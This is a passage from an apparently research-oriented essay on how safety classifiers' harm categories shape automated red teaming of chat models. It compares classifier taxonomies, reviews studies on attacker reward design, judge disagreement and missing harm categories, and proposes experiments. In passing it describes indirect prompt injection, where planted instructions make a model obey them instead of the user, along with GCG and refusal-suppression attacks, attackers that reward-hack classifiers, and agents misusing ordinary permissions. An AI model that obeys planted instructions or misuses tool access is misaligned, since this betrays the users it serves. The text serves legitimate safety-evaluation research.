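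OpenAI's illicit category covers some kinds of **cyberattack help** more clearly than others. It applies to content that "gives advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts". A step-by-step guide to breaking into a network clearly fits, but working malware supplied without explanation fits only if code counts as instruction. Meta avoids this question by listing hacking among the non-violent crimes that a reply must not enable, and its prompt text adds spyware and malware.

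**Defamation** is hard to detect because the classifier lacks the evidence it would need. Llama Guard 4's definition requires a statement to be "verifiably false", but the model sees only the conversation and can't look up whether a named accountant was ever convicted of fraud. Meta acknowledges that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require current factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where those harms matter a lot. A search scored by Llama Guard 4 might find few defamatory replies even if the target model often invents convictions. Perspective and OpenAI's service don't depend on whether a claim is true, so they would probably flag an abusive rant about the accountant but pass an invented conviction in neutral prose.

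Harmful actions by **software agents**, programs in which a language model uses tools to act on a user's behalf, can fall outside the published categories. When a developer requests moderation along with a generated reply, OpenAI's service checks the arguments that an agent passes to its tools and the outputs that come back. It would therefore check a command to delete a customer's records, but no category would apply because the command isn't harassing, sexual or violent. Llama Guard 4's code interpreter category covers attacks such as overloading a server or escaping from a restricted environment, but not an agent that uses its ordinary permissions to do something harmful.

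The rows for delusions and emotional dependence are nearly empty, and adding a category for each probably wouldn't be enough for a classifier to detect them. Either harm may build up over weeks of warm, agreeable messages that each look harmless, so the classifier would also need the whole conversation. For gambling, a definition might be enough. OpenAI's and Meta's definitions don't mention it, so they don't cover a chatbot that urges a self-described addict to place one more legal bet.

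Makers seldom explain what they leave out, but da Cruz Filho and colleagues do. They left out elections and disinformation because that part of the MLCommons standard was still unstable, and code interpreter abuse because their product doesn't run code. They treat attempts to override a model's instructions as a separate line of research. These reasons are sensible for one product, but a team that reused the classifier to test an agent would inherit the omissions even where the reasons didn't apply.

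### Translating between lists

In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) had to translate the categories of six other classifiers into their own before comparing those classifiers with theirs. LionGuard 2 is a small classifier that the Singapore government uses on its own services. Its six categories are hateful content, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and misconduct.

Few categories had exactly one counterpart. The "Hate" category in Microsoft's Azure service mapped to either insults or hate, and OpenAI's "illicit/violent" mapped to violence and misconduct together. Four of Llama Guard 3's categories (specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property and elections) had no counterpart. About a third of the 45 categories in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, also had none, including medical advice, fake news and the promotion of extremism.

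The translations don't always put the same harm in the same category. Tan and colleagues filed Llama Guard's defamation category under insults but SORRY-Bench's "Libelous Words" under misconduct. They filed OpenAI's threatening harassment under violence but SORRY-Bench's "Threatening Words" under misconduct. I doubt this is carelessness, because a threat is both violent and a form of misconduct, and nothing in the two source lists determines which aspect should count.

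These choices affected the results. Tan and colleagues ignored predictions in any category without a counterpart, so a system got no credit for recognising dangerous medical advice. On a benchmark of Singaporean text, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 3.0% for insults and OpenAI's service 50.5%. F1 is high only when a classifier catches most of the harmful texts and most of its flags are correct. Llama Guard could correctly flag an insult only under its defamation category, so the 3.0% mainly reflects a taxonomy gap, although it looks like poor accuracy. The ranking reversed on SimpleSafetyTests, which covers severe harms such as suicide, violence and child abuse. Llama Guard 4 scored 98.0% there and OpenAI's service 81.0%.

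Local law and custom also change what a familiar category contains. Tan and colleagues based LionGuard 2's definition of hate on the traits that Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines protect, which include age and marital status but not sexuality. Their labelling instructions therefore put derogatory language about gay people under insults. OpenAI's definition of hate names sexual orientation but neither age nor marital status. Both classifiers could still flag text attacking gay people as harmful. But a search that rewarded only the hate score would favour such text when it used OpenAI's classifier and not when it used LionGuard 2.

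### A slur that is sometimes not an insult

A definition can also leave some cases undecided within a category that every list includes. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested hate categories on reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted community use among themselves to express pride or friendship. The test used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had annotated each post, and in about 59% of the posts the majority judged the use to be reclaimed.

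Llama Guard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed use of a slur does neither, so a classifier that followed the definition would pass it. But Llama Guard 3 often flagged reclaimed uses and gave them largely the same categories as hostile uses, overwhelmingly hate. The study covered eight current models and Perspective, and none agreed reliably with the annotators. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

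OpenAI's service made mistakes in both directions. It gave many reclaimed posts high scores for harassment or hate, but gave many derogatory posts containing one sexist slur scores close to zero for hate. In a red-teaming run, the first kind of mistake would reward the attacker for harmless text, and the second would cause the run to miss derogatory text in a category that the list formally covers.

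Llama Guard 3 made classification errors under the wording of its own policy. ShieldGemma's hate policy can contradict itself, because it prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, and a reclaimed slur can be both. Chance and Chang tried to fix this by adding a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change improved the identification of reclaimed use overall, raising F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, but increased the risk of letting real abuse through.

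The exact figures are somewhat unreliable because the sample is small, the annotators often disagreed, and Chance and Chang had to treat any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. Their explanation is still convincing. Whether a slur is affectionate depends on who is speaking to whom, which the text often doesn't reveal, and rewording the category can't supply that information. A chatbot belongs to no such community, so the question mostly arises when it drafts a message for a user. The scoring classifier would then need information about the user.

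### A shared standard, local lists or thousands of labels

The best argument for a shared standard is that it makes results comparable. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues derived their categories from AILuminate because, they argue, verdicts from a home-made list can't be compared across systems or cited. Meta's model card, for example, omits comparisons with competing classifiers because those classifiers follow different policies. If two companies report attack success rates for non-violent crimes under the same definition, a customer can at least begin to compare their chatbots.

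Classifiers that share a standard are comparable only if their developers keep its categories unchanged, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues changed them. They merged the 12 hazards into seven categories, partly because public training data for some hazards was too scarce for separate categories. They combined violent crimes with indiscriminate weapons, and defamation with hate. They also extended the privacy category to confidential corporate information, which they say no public standard covers. A verdict in a merged category doesn't identify which of the original hazards was present. Although they started from a standard, they could not score their classifiers directly against ShieldGemma or WildGuard, another open guard model, because those use different lists.

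Perspective became the standard instrument by default. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers kept using it because earlier studies had, which made results easy to compare but was no evidence of its validity. Some papers used its toxicity score to measure hate speech or a language model's safety, though Jigsaw had defined it to measure neither. If a standard instrument leaves out a harm, every study that uses it will report that the harm is rare, and that agreement can be mistaken for a finding.

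**Local lists** fit the people they protect better. When Tan and colleagues trained LionGuard 2's design on different data, the average F1 was 80.3% with Singaporean comments alone, 45.3% with public English datasets alone, and 81.5% with both. This supports local training data more than local categories, since the comments mix English with Malay, Chinese and local slang, which a foreign classifier might misread whatever categories it used. On 391 test cases written by native speakers in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, LionGuard 2 classified 70.6% correctly, against 43.0% for OpenAI's service and 51.9% for Llama Guard 4. Microsoft's Azure service did slightly better, at 72.6%, largely because LionGuard 2 scored only 40.7% in Tamil.

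A local list takes more work to maintain, because somebody has to write the definitions and find annotators who know the language and the law. It can also be narrow. LionGuard 2's six categories suit its makers' needs, but in Tan and colleagues' mapping, its misconduct category leaves out privacy, medical advice and misinformation. A search scored by LionGuard 2 could be very good at finding Singaporean insults and still miss false health claims that are as harmful in Singapore as anywhere else.

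Much finer lists may leave fewer gaps. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier built on 46 written policies and 2,940 subcategories, and argues that coarse lists make rare harms hard to cover and failures hard to diagnose. For every harmful subcategory, its developers generated harmless prompts with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent. For example, a question about how a scam works might come from a fraudster or from someone who wants to warn a relative. Training on such pairs discourages a classifier from reacting to keywords. This could reduce reward hacking in automated red teaming, since fewer harmless texts would score as harmful.

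The smaller version of HaloGuard averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks. It missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, and it outperformed open classifiers more than thirty times its size. Those benchmarks test whether a classifier correctly labels prompts as harmful or harmless, according to labels other teams assigned under their own, mostly coarser, policies. The results therefore show that the training method works well, but not that 2,940 subcategories catch harms that 14 would miss. HaloGuard also classifies only prompts so far, so this release can't judge the target's reply, which the scoring classifier has to do in the loop described earlier.

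Finer categories also require more training data. HaloGuard needed about 1.26 million records in 46 languages, an average of roughly 430 for each subcategory, or fewer than ten in each language. No team could collect so many rare examples by hand, so a language model wrote most of them, and the classifier learned each harm largely as that model portrayed it. The labels are harder to check, too. Ghosh and colleagues' annotators agreed about 74% of the time when choosing among some twenty categories, and agreement would probably be lower with thousands.

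A more detailed list doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of harm. Seventeen of HaloGuard's 46 policies describe harmless content, which leaves 29 for harm. Dividing fraud into a hundred kinds would help a team see which kinds its search has missed, but it wouldn't help with emotional dependence if none of the 29 policies covers that. Opir's 996 labels add both detail and range. They consist of 16 broad categories, 126 narrower ones and 854 specific labels, of which 60 cover information integrity and manipulation and 79 cover the security and reliability of AI systems. Its categories for attacks on AI systems include unsafe autonomy and tool-use risk, so Opir addresses software agents more directly than any list in the table.

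Even so, the number overstates Opir's coverage of harm. Forty-four of the 996 labels mark benign or uncertain content, which Stepanov and Smechov included to teach the classifier not to flag harmless discussion of sensitive subjects. The rest are spread unevenly, with 177 specific labels for biological, medical and environmental harm and 30 for self-harm and suicide. A search that rewarded each newly reached label equally would offer almost six times as many rewards for the first group as for the second, regardless of how much each matters to the chatbot's users.

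A red team could combine these approaches by using a broad, detailed list suited to its own users to reward the search, then rescoring the same replies with an unmodified AILuminate list for comparison with other companies. This requires a second round of scoring and some duplicated work, but the harms the attacker is rewarded for finding would no longer depend on the public standard.

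## Experiments that change what the search is rewarded for

If a classifier's harm taxonomy limits what a search finds, changing the reward should lead the search to different harms, even with the same attacker and target. Several teams have changed the reward, but mostly to build a stronger attacker, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effect of the taxonomy.

### A classifier built from the target's own output

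In 2023, Casper and colleagues made an early comparison to test their proposal that people should read a model's output before any search begins. Their method has three steps, which they call explore, establish and exploit. In the first, they collect many outputs from the target, group them by similarity and sample evenly from the groups, so that unusual outputs get as much attention as common ones. In the second, people read the sample, choose a set of labels and apply them, and the team trains a classifier on the labeled outputs. In the third, they use reinforcement learning to train an attacker against that classifier, with a bonus for varied prompts.

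They used the method to look for false statements from a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. After reading the sample, they added a third label, "neither", because many statements were opinions, or too vague or obscure for a typical person to call true or false. Contractors gave each of 20,000 statements two independent labels. In the resulting dataset, CommonClaim, 60% of the statements are true by common knowledge, 22% are false and 18% are neither.

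As a control, Casper and colleagues trained another classifier on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 claims labeled only true or false. The replies from the CREAK search had no apparent tendency to be untrue, although its classifier marked 95% of them false, compared with the 74% that the CommonClaim classifier marked false in its own search. The CREAK replies tended to be toxic descriptions of violent events that made no factual claim. The CommonClaim attackers wrote mostly about Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama and Russia, and drew replies that resembled political misinformation, although the CommonClaim classifier's training data contained hardly any politics.

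Casper and colleagues give the "neither" label much of the credit. A classifier with two labels has to call a non-claim either true or false, and a search can exploit that. This is plausible, but another of their tests suggests that the extra label wasn't enough on its own. They had ChatGPT label the same 20,000 statements with the same three labels, and a classifier trained on the results was also easy to fool. ChatGPT's labels matched the human ones on only about 54% of the statements, so the quality of the labelling must have mattered too.

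The CommonClaim search may not have found many real falsehoods either. Its classifier correctly labelled only 44% of the false statements and 19% of the "neither" statements in a validation set. Most of the ten replies that Casper and colleagues print are garbled, and one refers to a "President Donald Trudeau". The comparison is fairly good evidence that a badly matched reward misdirects a search, but weaker evidence that a custom-made reward fixes the problem.

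### Swapping the guard model

*There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) trained an attacker to hold whole conversations. One part chooses a strategy for the next turn and another writes the message. The reward is a guard model's probability that the target's reply is unsafe, minus its probability that the attacker's message is unsafe. The subtraction favours innocent-looking messages that draw out harmful replies. It doesn't help find harms missing from the guard's taxonomy, because the guard would give those replies a low score however innocently the attacker had asked.

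Belaire and colleagues trained the attacker with four different guards to see how much the guard matters. They then attacked Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model from Meta, allowing five turns per conversation. The goals came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Guard model used as the reward | Parameters | Harm categories | Success rate on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 14 | 75.2% |
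| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 13 | 75.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 8 billion | 11 | 69.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 2 billion | 4 | 62.2% |

The success rate rises with the length of the list, as one would expect if a longer list rewards more kinds of attack. But the model, its training and its categories all changed together. Belaire and colleagues attribute the differences to the general strength of the guards. The two versions of Llama Guard 3 have nearly the same list and produce almost identical results, although one has an eighth of the other's parameters, which suggests that size matters little. The experiment can't separate the effect of the training data from that of the categories. ShieldGemma's value as a reward also depends on which policies the experimenters gave it to check.

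A breakdown by type of harm would be more informative than the overall rate. The attacker trained with ShieldGemma should fall behind mainly on requests outside ShieldGemma's four categories if the list is responsible, and on every type of request if ShieldGemma is simply a worse classifier. HarmBench already sorts its requests into groups, so the comparison would need no new training. The judge used at test time also matters, because a judge from the Llama Guard family would share blind spots with three of the four rewards and could overstate the success of the attackers trained on them.

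Yun and colleagues made a similar swap in *Active Attacks*, replacing Llama Guard 2 with HarmAug-Guard to test whether their method would work with another classifier. It still beat the earlier method: 87.35% of its prompts drew a toxic reply, compared with 82.03% for the earlier method. (The 87.35%, with the same margin of 0.15, also appears in their results for Llama Guard 2, so one of the two may be a copying error.) The comparison measures variety only by the average distance between prompts, which can't show whether the new guard led the search to different kinds of harm.

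### Making old rewards disappear

In their main experiments, Yun and colleagues kept Llama Guard 2 as the classifier and retrained the target instead. The method from Lee and colleagues collapsed onto privacy, and nearly all its samples were questions about how to find out where somebody lives. Two other reinforcement-learning methods, one of them with a novelty bonus, got stuck on breaking into computer networks. All three methods had the same target and reward, so the category in which a search gets stuck depends partly on the training method, and perhaps on luck, as well as on the classifier.

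Yun and colleagues compared their method, Active Attacks, with the earlier one by training copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to refuse the prompts one method had found, then attacking them with the other. Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on the earlier method's prompts, while the earlier method succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts. The paper's headline gain of more than 400 times is the ratio of these two rates, so it depends heavily on the very small 0.07%. Averaged over four targets, the rates were about 28% and 0.24%. That gap is still large, though the 31.28% had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across three runs.

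Yun and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to compute the reward, to judge which attacks had succeeded and to measure the diversity of those attacks. They had noticed that prompts could differ in wording and meaning, by the usual measure, while all falling into one category, so they added a measure based on Llama Guard 2's labels. Two prompts are at distance 0 if they share a category and 1 if they don't. A search would therefore get no credit for discovering a new kind of harm.

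Even within the list, the search reached only six of the 11 categories against Qwen2.5-1.5B, and some of its finds look harmless. Yun and colleagues' example for specialized advice is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the target answered with ordinary information about antitoxin. Against Google's Gemma, the example for the same category is a request to research Spanish laws against assault. For privacy, it is a question about how to get a US senator's phone number, and the reply points to the senator's official website. These cases resemble the problem described earlier with Llama Guard 4's wording on specialized advice. When retraining blocked the easy attacks, the search apparently shifted to harmless questions in broadly defined categories, and the diversity measure counted them as progress.

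### Rewarding a specific goal as well

A team can also reward the attacker for something other than the classifier's verdict. Beutel and colleagues wrote a separate yes-or-no question for each attack goal, such as whether the reply explains in detail how to embezzle money. A language model answers the question, and its probability of "yes" is the goal score. For unsafe content, this score and the one from OpenAI's moderation service each make up half of the reward.

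The result is then multiplied by other factors for diversity and length. Before these factors are applied, an attacker earns 0.95 for a reply that fully meets its goal and has a moderation score of 0.9. It earns 0.55 if the moderation score is 0.1, as it might be for an unlisted harm. If the attacker ignores its goal and elicits something else with a moderation score of 0.9, it earns 0.45.

Eliciting an unlisted harm therefore scores slightly higher than ignoring the goal, but only an attacker that can do so reliably benefits from trying. If a failed attempt scores nothing and the attacker can always get 0.45 by ignoring the goal, pursuing the goal is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 47% of the time for a listed harm (0.45/0.95) and more than 82% of the time for an unlisted one (0.45/0.55). Multiplying the two scores, which Beutel and colleagues mention as an alternative, would remove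 the easy 0.45 but make the reward depend far more on the moderation list. The two replies that met their goals would then score 0.9 for the listed harm and 0.1 for the unlisted one.

Beutel and colleagues tested several reinforcement-learning methods against GPT-4 Turbo and concluded that the attacker often optimised for moderation and largely ignored the goal. The methods succeeded 69% to 96% of the time by the moderation score, but only 0% to 15% of the time by the goal-specific test. The attacker trained on moderation alone had the highest moderation success (96%) and the lowest goal success (0%). Adding the goal score to the reward raised goal success to 15% in the best case, but to only 3% in the versions that also rewarded a change of style from one attempt to the next.

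Belaire and colleagues' attacker could drift in the same way, because it receives a goal but only the guard model's scores measure the harm. In one of their printed dialogues, the goal is a blog post that glorifies self-harm, but the target ends up describing how to taunt people and make their lives miserable. That is harmful, but it isn't the assigned goal. If the goal had been a harm missing from the guard model's taxonomy, a report might have recorded a success even though that harm never appeared.

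Beutel and colleagues' attackers followed their goals much better in another task, indirect prompt injection, where the goal-specific test alone decided success. In this attack, somebody plants instructions in a web page or a tool's output, and the model obeys them instead of the user. The planted instructions told the model to do things like add a link or answer in a certain style. Nothing in such a reply would lead a moderation service to flag it, and no general classifier could judge it, because another user might have asked for the same link. Beutel and colleagues therefore couldn't run the standard moderation-based methods on this task. With goal-specific tests, their trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time on average, against 2% for an untrained one.

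The two tasks differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but the second is the best evidence here that a search can pursue a harm that is not on any category list, as long as each goal comes with its own test. The search still has to be given goals, which in this case GPT-4 Turbo wrote from a few types the team had chosen.

### Changing the instructions and keeping the judge

A category list can also enter red teaming through the goals. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied the goals while holding the scoring fixed. They took the instructions from five real exercises in which people had attacked AI systems, and had a language model rewrite each set for autonomy harm, physical harm and psychological harm, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed instructions named only the area, the next level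 narrowed it to loss of life, and the most detailed level added a particular poison.

That made 45 sets of instructions. One attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the team ran each attack against five targets. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. A single judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every reply.

The level of detail in the instructions had a modest effect overall. The success rate was 18.3% at the least detailed level, 16.1% at the middle level and 17.3% at the most detailed. The effect varied by type of harm. As detail increased, success fell steadily for autonomy, from 19.2% to 15.3%, and for physical harm, from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. The effect was clearest for GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets. Its rate for physical harm dropped from 13.9% to about 5% once the instructions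 were more specific than the general area, probably because explicit mentions of severe harm triggered refusals.

Instructions that defined the harm had a lower success rate (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%), but this evidence doesn't yet justify removing definitions from a red team's instructions. Feffer and colleagues assigned the levels of detail themselves, but the definitions came with the original texts. They acknowledge that, with only five texts, any other difference between the texts could explain the result. A lower success rate also isn't necessarily worse. An attacker with a vague goal can succeed with whatever version of the harm is easiest, while one with a precise goal may fail often and still reveal more about the harm that the developers care about.

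In Feffer and colleagues' statistical model, a typical change in the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target shifted them by 1.31. A company could therefore change its reported success rate almost as much by testing for a different harm as by testing a different chatbot. Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions didn't cover. Their experiment supports this for the goals, but they used the same judge throughout, so it didn't test what happens when the instructions name a harm that the reward ignores.

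### Looking for missing types of harm

In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual measure of success. They counted an attack as successful if Perspective failed to flag a toxic comment and the comment belonged to a type of harm absent from the examples the search began with. This measure almost directly rewards finding the classifier's blind spots.

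The experiment used forum comments that people had labelled with five types of toxicity: identity attacks, insults, obscenity, sexually explicit content and threats. For each type, the researchers picked 25 toxic comments without it and had several programs rewrite them. Google's PaLM 2 language model then judged whether the missing type had appeared. One program fooled Perspective in 35% to 49% of its rewrites, but these seldom went beyond the types of toxicity in the original comments. Another had a language model name further kinds of toxicity, such as misogyny, and then rewrite each comment to fit one of them. It did best on three of the five types, though only 3.5% to 5.0% of its rewrites for those types both fooled Perspective and contained the missing type. No method exceeded 5.4% on any type.

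The true rates may be lower still. PaLM 2 recognised the types with 76% to 86% accuracy, which leaves a lot of room for error in a rate of 5%. One of the simplest methods only replaced words with synonyms, yet PaLM 2 found obscenity in 34% of the rewritten comments when the originals supposedly had none. Synonyms are unlikely to have added that much obscenity, so many of the apparently new types were probably labelling mistakes.

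Lal and colleagues removed each type from the starting comments but didn't change the classifier. Perspective scores threats, insults and identity attacks, so its misses were mostly errors on types it already covers. The experiment therefore can't show how a search behaves when a type of harm is missing from the classifier's own list. It does show that rewriting known attacks is an unreliable way to reach a type of harm those attacks don't include, even a familiar one like threats.

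Searching for a type of violation is much easier when the team knows that it is missing. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that checks each of a software agent's actions before it runs. Their taxonomy describes a violation by what the agent violated (12 categories), how it erred (10), what harm resulted (10) and where the unsafe pressure came from (8). Recordings of agents at work contained few or no examples of several categories, so in each round of red teaming the team listed the categories that had too few verified examples or that the monitor often got wrong. Language models playing specialists in fields such as operations and security then wrote new scenarios for these categories.

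A reviewing model checked the scenarios, and each harmful one came with a harmless twin that differed in a single detail, such as a permission or the recipient of a message. With this extra training data, the monitor caught more violations and blocked less harmless work. Gu and colleagues directed the search toward categories with few examples, whereas the usual reward leads an attacker to repeat what already works. But their approach can't detect a shortage of examples in a category that the taxonomy leaves out.

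The same study gives a reason not to use an ordinary guard model as the reward when testing agents. On benchmarks of agent behaviour, Llama Guard 3 8B failed to step in before the harm in 47.0% of the harmful runs, compared with 21.7% for the larger version of StepSafe. Gu and colleagues explain that violations by agents often look harmless as text. A search that used Llama Guard as its reward would probably receive no reward for many of them.

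### Removing one category at a time

None of these experiments changed only the category list. An experimenter could run that test with a guard model that takes its policy from the prompt, because deleting one category from the prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Llama Guard is well suited to this because Inan and colleagues trained it on examples with categories deleted.

The experimenter would first check that deleting a category changes the guard model's scores as intended. If the deleted category is privacy, the model should score a fixed set of privacy-violating replies much lower with the shortened list than with the full one, while its scores for other harms stay roughly the same. If the privacy scores barely change, the list isn't controlling what the model flags, and training an attacker against it would not test the effect of removing the category. Reordering the full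 list would be a useful control, because changing the prompt may shift the scores by itself.

The experimenter would then train one set of attackers with a reward based on the full list and another with a reward that omits privacy, keeping the target, the starting model and the number of training steps the same. The goals in the attackers' instructions shouldn't mention privacy for either set, since that would reintroduce the category removed from the second reward. Another pair of runs could mention privacy in both sets of goals, to test whether naming a harm there makes up for leaving it out of the reward. Beutel and colleagues' results suggest that it would help only a little.

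The experiment should measure how often the target's replies violate privacy. A separate judge has to decide this from a sample of all the replies, preferably people who don't know which list produced each one. Reading only the recorded successes would guarantee a drop, because under the shortened list no success can be recorded as a privacy violation.

The experiment should also include an untrained attacker as a baseline. In the earlier worked example, the ideal attacker elicited an unlisted harm less often than the untrained model did. Without this baseline, the experimenter could see that removing a category reduces its discovery, but not whether the trained attacker finds that harm less often than an untrained one would.

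Repeating the test for every category would show how each deletion changes the number of harms found in every category. If the list matters as much as the theory implies, deleting a category should reduce the number of harms found in that category. Drops in other categories would show which harms a search tends to find together. Deleting hate, for instance, might also reduce the number of threats found. If privacy violations stayed common after privacy was deleted, a neighbouring category would probably be rewarding them, and deleting both categories would test that.

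The number of replies the judges need to read depends on the size of the effect. They would need about 8,000 from each set of attackers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the worked example's 1% from its 0.6% at the usual significance level. To distinguish 1% from 0.02%, they would need fewer than 1,000 from each set. These figures assume that the replies are independent, which they aren't when an attacker repeats itself. Several training runs per list therefore matter more than a larger sample from one run. In Beutel and colleagues' experiments, one method's success rate had a margin of 42 percentage points across three runs.

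The experiment would take a manageable amount of computing. Belaire and colleagues trained their attacker in about ten hours on two high-end graphics processors. Five runs with the full list of 14 categories and five with each category deleted in turn make 75 runs, or about 1,500 processor-hours.

With small changes, the same design could test definition gaps. The experimenter would keep the category but narrow its wording, for example by limiting election misinformation to the time and place of voting, and then count how many false claims about candidates the search finds. The experimenter could also add a category for emotional dependence and check whether the search begins to find it.

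Deleting a category from the prompt only approximates a real gap in the taxonomy. Llama Guard was trained on examples of privacy violations, so it may still give them slightly higher scores after the category is deleted, and those scores would help guide the attacker toward them. A harm that was never in the training data might get no such increase, so the experiment would probably understate how much a search misses.

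## Experiments that judge the same outputs with different classifiers

Changing the reward changes both which harms a search elicits and which ones the run records as successes. To study only the second effect, a researcher can save the target's replies and have several judges score them. A judge is any program or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. Because every judge scores the same replies, any difference between the success rates must come from the judges. This kind of experiment can't show what a search with a different reward would have found.

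*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) illustrates the problem with comparing judges on different replies. In its experiments, the judge model also guided the attack, so each judge had its own run. One attack succeeded 6% of the time with one judge and 88% with another. The gap may come from both lenient judging and differences in the replies, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

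In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models and scored the same replies in three ways. One attack, which translated requests into languages such as Zulu, ranked first under keyword matching, with a success rate of 96.0%, and last under a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was, with 2.7%. Keyword matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The two methods differed on whether the model had answered at all, so even a gap this large between judges isn't necessarily evidence about their harm categories.

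### Where studies get their criteria

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, examined both the judges and the studies that use them. They searched six major venues for research on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction, and kept 76 papers reporting red teaming of text-based language models or agents. Of these, 53 reused an existing risk taxonomy, 4 proposed one and 19 used none. Some of the reused taxonomies came from benchmark datasets, earlier papers and companies' usage policies, and others came from Llama Guard 2, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective.

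Only five papers developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 used whatever definition the judge model applied, and 23 gave no definition. About half (39) used a named classifier as a judge, most often Llama Guard. As with Perspective, a gap in one popular classifier's taxonomy can therefore affect many studies.

The counts describe these 76 papers better than the field as a whole, because the search ended in June 2025, left out preprints and company reports, and could miss studies that use the term "jailbreak" instead of "red teaming". The search also required the word "framework", "taxonomy" or "guideline", so papers that use a taxonomy may be overrepresented.

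### Eight judges and one set of replies

Wan and colleagues then had eight judges from these papers score the same 2,080 replies. The replies came from two of Meta's open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each model received all 520 requests in AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, under two attacks. One attack, GCG, adds odd-looking text that a search has tuned to make the model comply. The other alters the model's internal activity to suppress refusals.

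Three of the judges were classifiers: Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's service and the *HarmBench* classifier (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). The HarmBench classifier receives a specific harmful behaviour, such as writing a fake news story, and decides whether the reply carries it out. Another judge looked for refusal phrases. The remaining four were GPT-4o with different instructions, which stated criteria for harm in two cases.

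The first author labelled all 1,040 GCG replies without seeing the judges' verdicts and counted 48 as successes. The table compares the judges with those labels. The agreement figure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Agreement | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
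| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's service | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
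| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

The success rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on most replies, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes, the replies a red team most needs them to judge correctly. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, since OpenAI's service agreed with the annotator on 92% of the replies but missed almost three-quarters of the successes.

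The choice of classifier could have reversed the conclusion about which model was safer. The annotator's labels show no meaningful difference between the models, and six of the eight judges put them within one percentage point of each other. But Llama 2 was more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 according to the HarmBench classifier, while Llama 3 was more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2 according to OpenAI's service. Only the difference found with OpenAI's service remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

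This problem did not affect large differences between attacks. Under every judge, the attack that suppresses refusals scored at least 58 percentage points above GCG on both models.

The cut-off can matter as much as the choice of judge. On the scale of 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes produced an overall success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score, as some papers do, produced 1.3%. The cut-off mattered much less on the scale of 0 to 10 because GPT-4o mostly gave scores of 0 or 10.

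### Missing categories and other causes

OpenAI's service has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful replies it missed were responses to requests for misinformation. A taxonomy gap would produce this pattern. The service's false alarms were mostly classifier errors. It scored each reply without seeing the request and flagged 34 harmless replies from Llama 3, 32 of which contained refusal phrases. Most of these were refusals to help make bombs or other weapons.

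The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out in the totals. Across both models, the service recorded 58 successes and the annotator recorded 48, but only 13 of the service's 58 were real. An attacker model trained on these scores would be rewarded for some refusals that mention bombs and would get little or nothing for most fake news.

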